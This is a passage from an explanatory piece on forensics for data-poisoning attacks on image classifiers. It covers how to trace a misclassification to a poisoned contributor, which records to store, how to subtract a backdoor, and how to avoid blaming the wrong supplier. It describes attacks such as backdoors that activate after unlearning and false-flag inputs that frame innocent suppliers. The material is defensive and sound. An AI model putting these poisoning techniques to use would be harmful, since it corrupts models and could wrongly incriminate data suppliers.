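where α is the smallest value that brings the attack's success rate on those images down to 1%. They scored each repair by multiplying the model's accuracy by the share of triggered images on which the attack failed. Their method averaged 90.3%, compared with 94.5% for models that had never seen the poison and 54.5% for *Potion*. But the trigger was a white patch in the corner of mislabelled images. An assembler who has noticed one misclassified dog has no trigger to put on new images, so for the attacker in the running example retraining is still the safer choice.

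Unlearning can also strengthen a backdoor. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes an attack in which the backdoor stays weak until the model's owner unlearns certain examples. A contributor could therefore activate the backdoor by asking the assembler to delete some of its data, so the assembler should test the model again after any unlearning.

### What to store before training

None of this works without records from before the fault appeared.

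| Method | What the assembler must have kept |
|---|---|
| *Poison Forensics* | Final model, all training data, training code |
| *UTrace* | Weights, step sizes and compressed gradients from each checkpoint |
| Retraining without a source | All training data, training code and settings |
| Subtracting a backdoor | Final model (the trigger images can be new) |

Each of the first three also needs the source of every example to identify the contributor responsible. For the running example, storing 64 numbers per image at each of 50 checkpoints takes about 1.3 gigabytes for 320 million numbers, plus the space for the 50 sets of weights. Rose and colleagues spaced their checkpoints evenly because nobody knows in advance when the model will learn the attack, and they warn that this could miss an attack learned very early or late.

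The assembler also has to keep the suspicious input exactly as the model received it. Mirroring the target image was enough to stop most feature-collision attacks, so a similar photograph of the same dog might not reproduce the error. Keeping every user's photographs would be a privacy problem, but a system could keep them for a few weeks, or only when a user reports a mistake.

### Before blaming a contributor

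A wrong answer may have nothing to do with poisoning. An ordinary mistake depends on every kind of training data, so Shan and colleagues rule out poisoning if making the model forget either of the first two clusters changes the error. They ran this check on 2,000 inputs that an attacker had altered after training and on 500 ordinary mistakes, and it ruled out poisoning every time.

An honest contributor with unusual pictures, like source B, may score high for many errors. To check for this, the assembler can trace a hundred ordinary mistakes and count how often each contributor ranks first. If the museum with the stuffed animals ranks first for half of them, ranking first in the suspicious case is only weak evidence against it.

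Someone may also try to get the wrong contributor blamed. Shan and colleagues warn of a "false flag" attack, in which a crafted input makes the trace point to an innocent supplier. Rose and colleagues assume that whoever reports an error is honest, but note that a malicious user could try to incriminate a contributor. The reporter's identity therefore matters, as does whether other inputs lead to the same source.

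If the flagged images were altered, the hashes in the contributor's signed manifest show whether this happened before or after signing. A change after signing may have happened in transit or on the assembler's own server. Even if the change came before signing, the contributor may not be responsible, because an intruder, a freelancer or an earlier supplier could have made it. The contributor may be able to settle the question by producing the original photographs.

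The assembler can leave a source out of the next training run on fairly weak evidence, because a mistake loses only some data and can be reversed. Accusing a supplier requires much stronger evidence, because it can put the supplier out of business. Shan and colleagues recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone makes a lasting decision.
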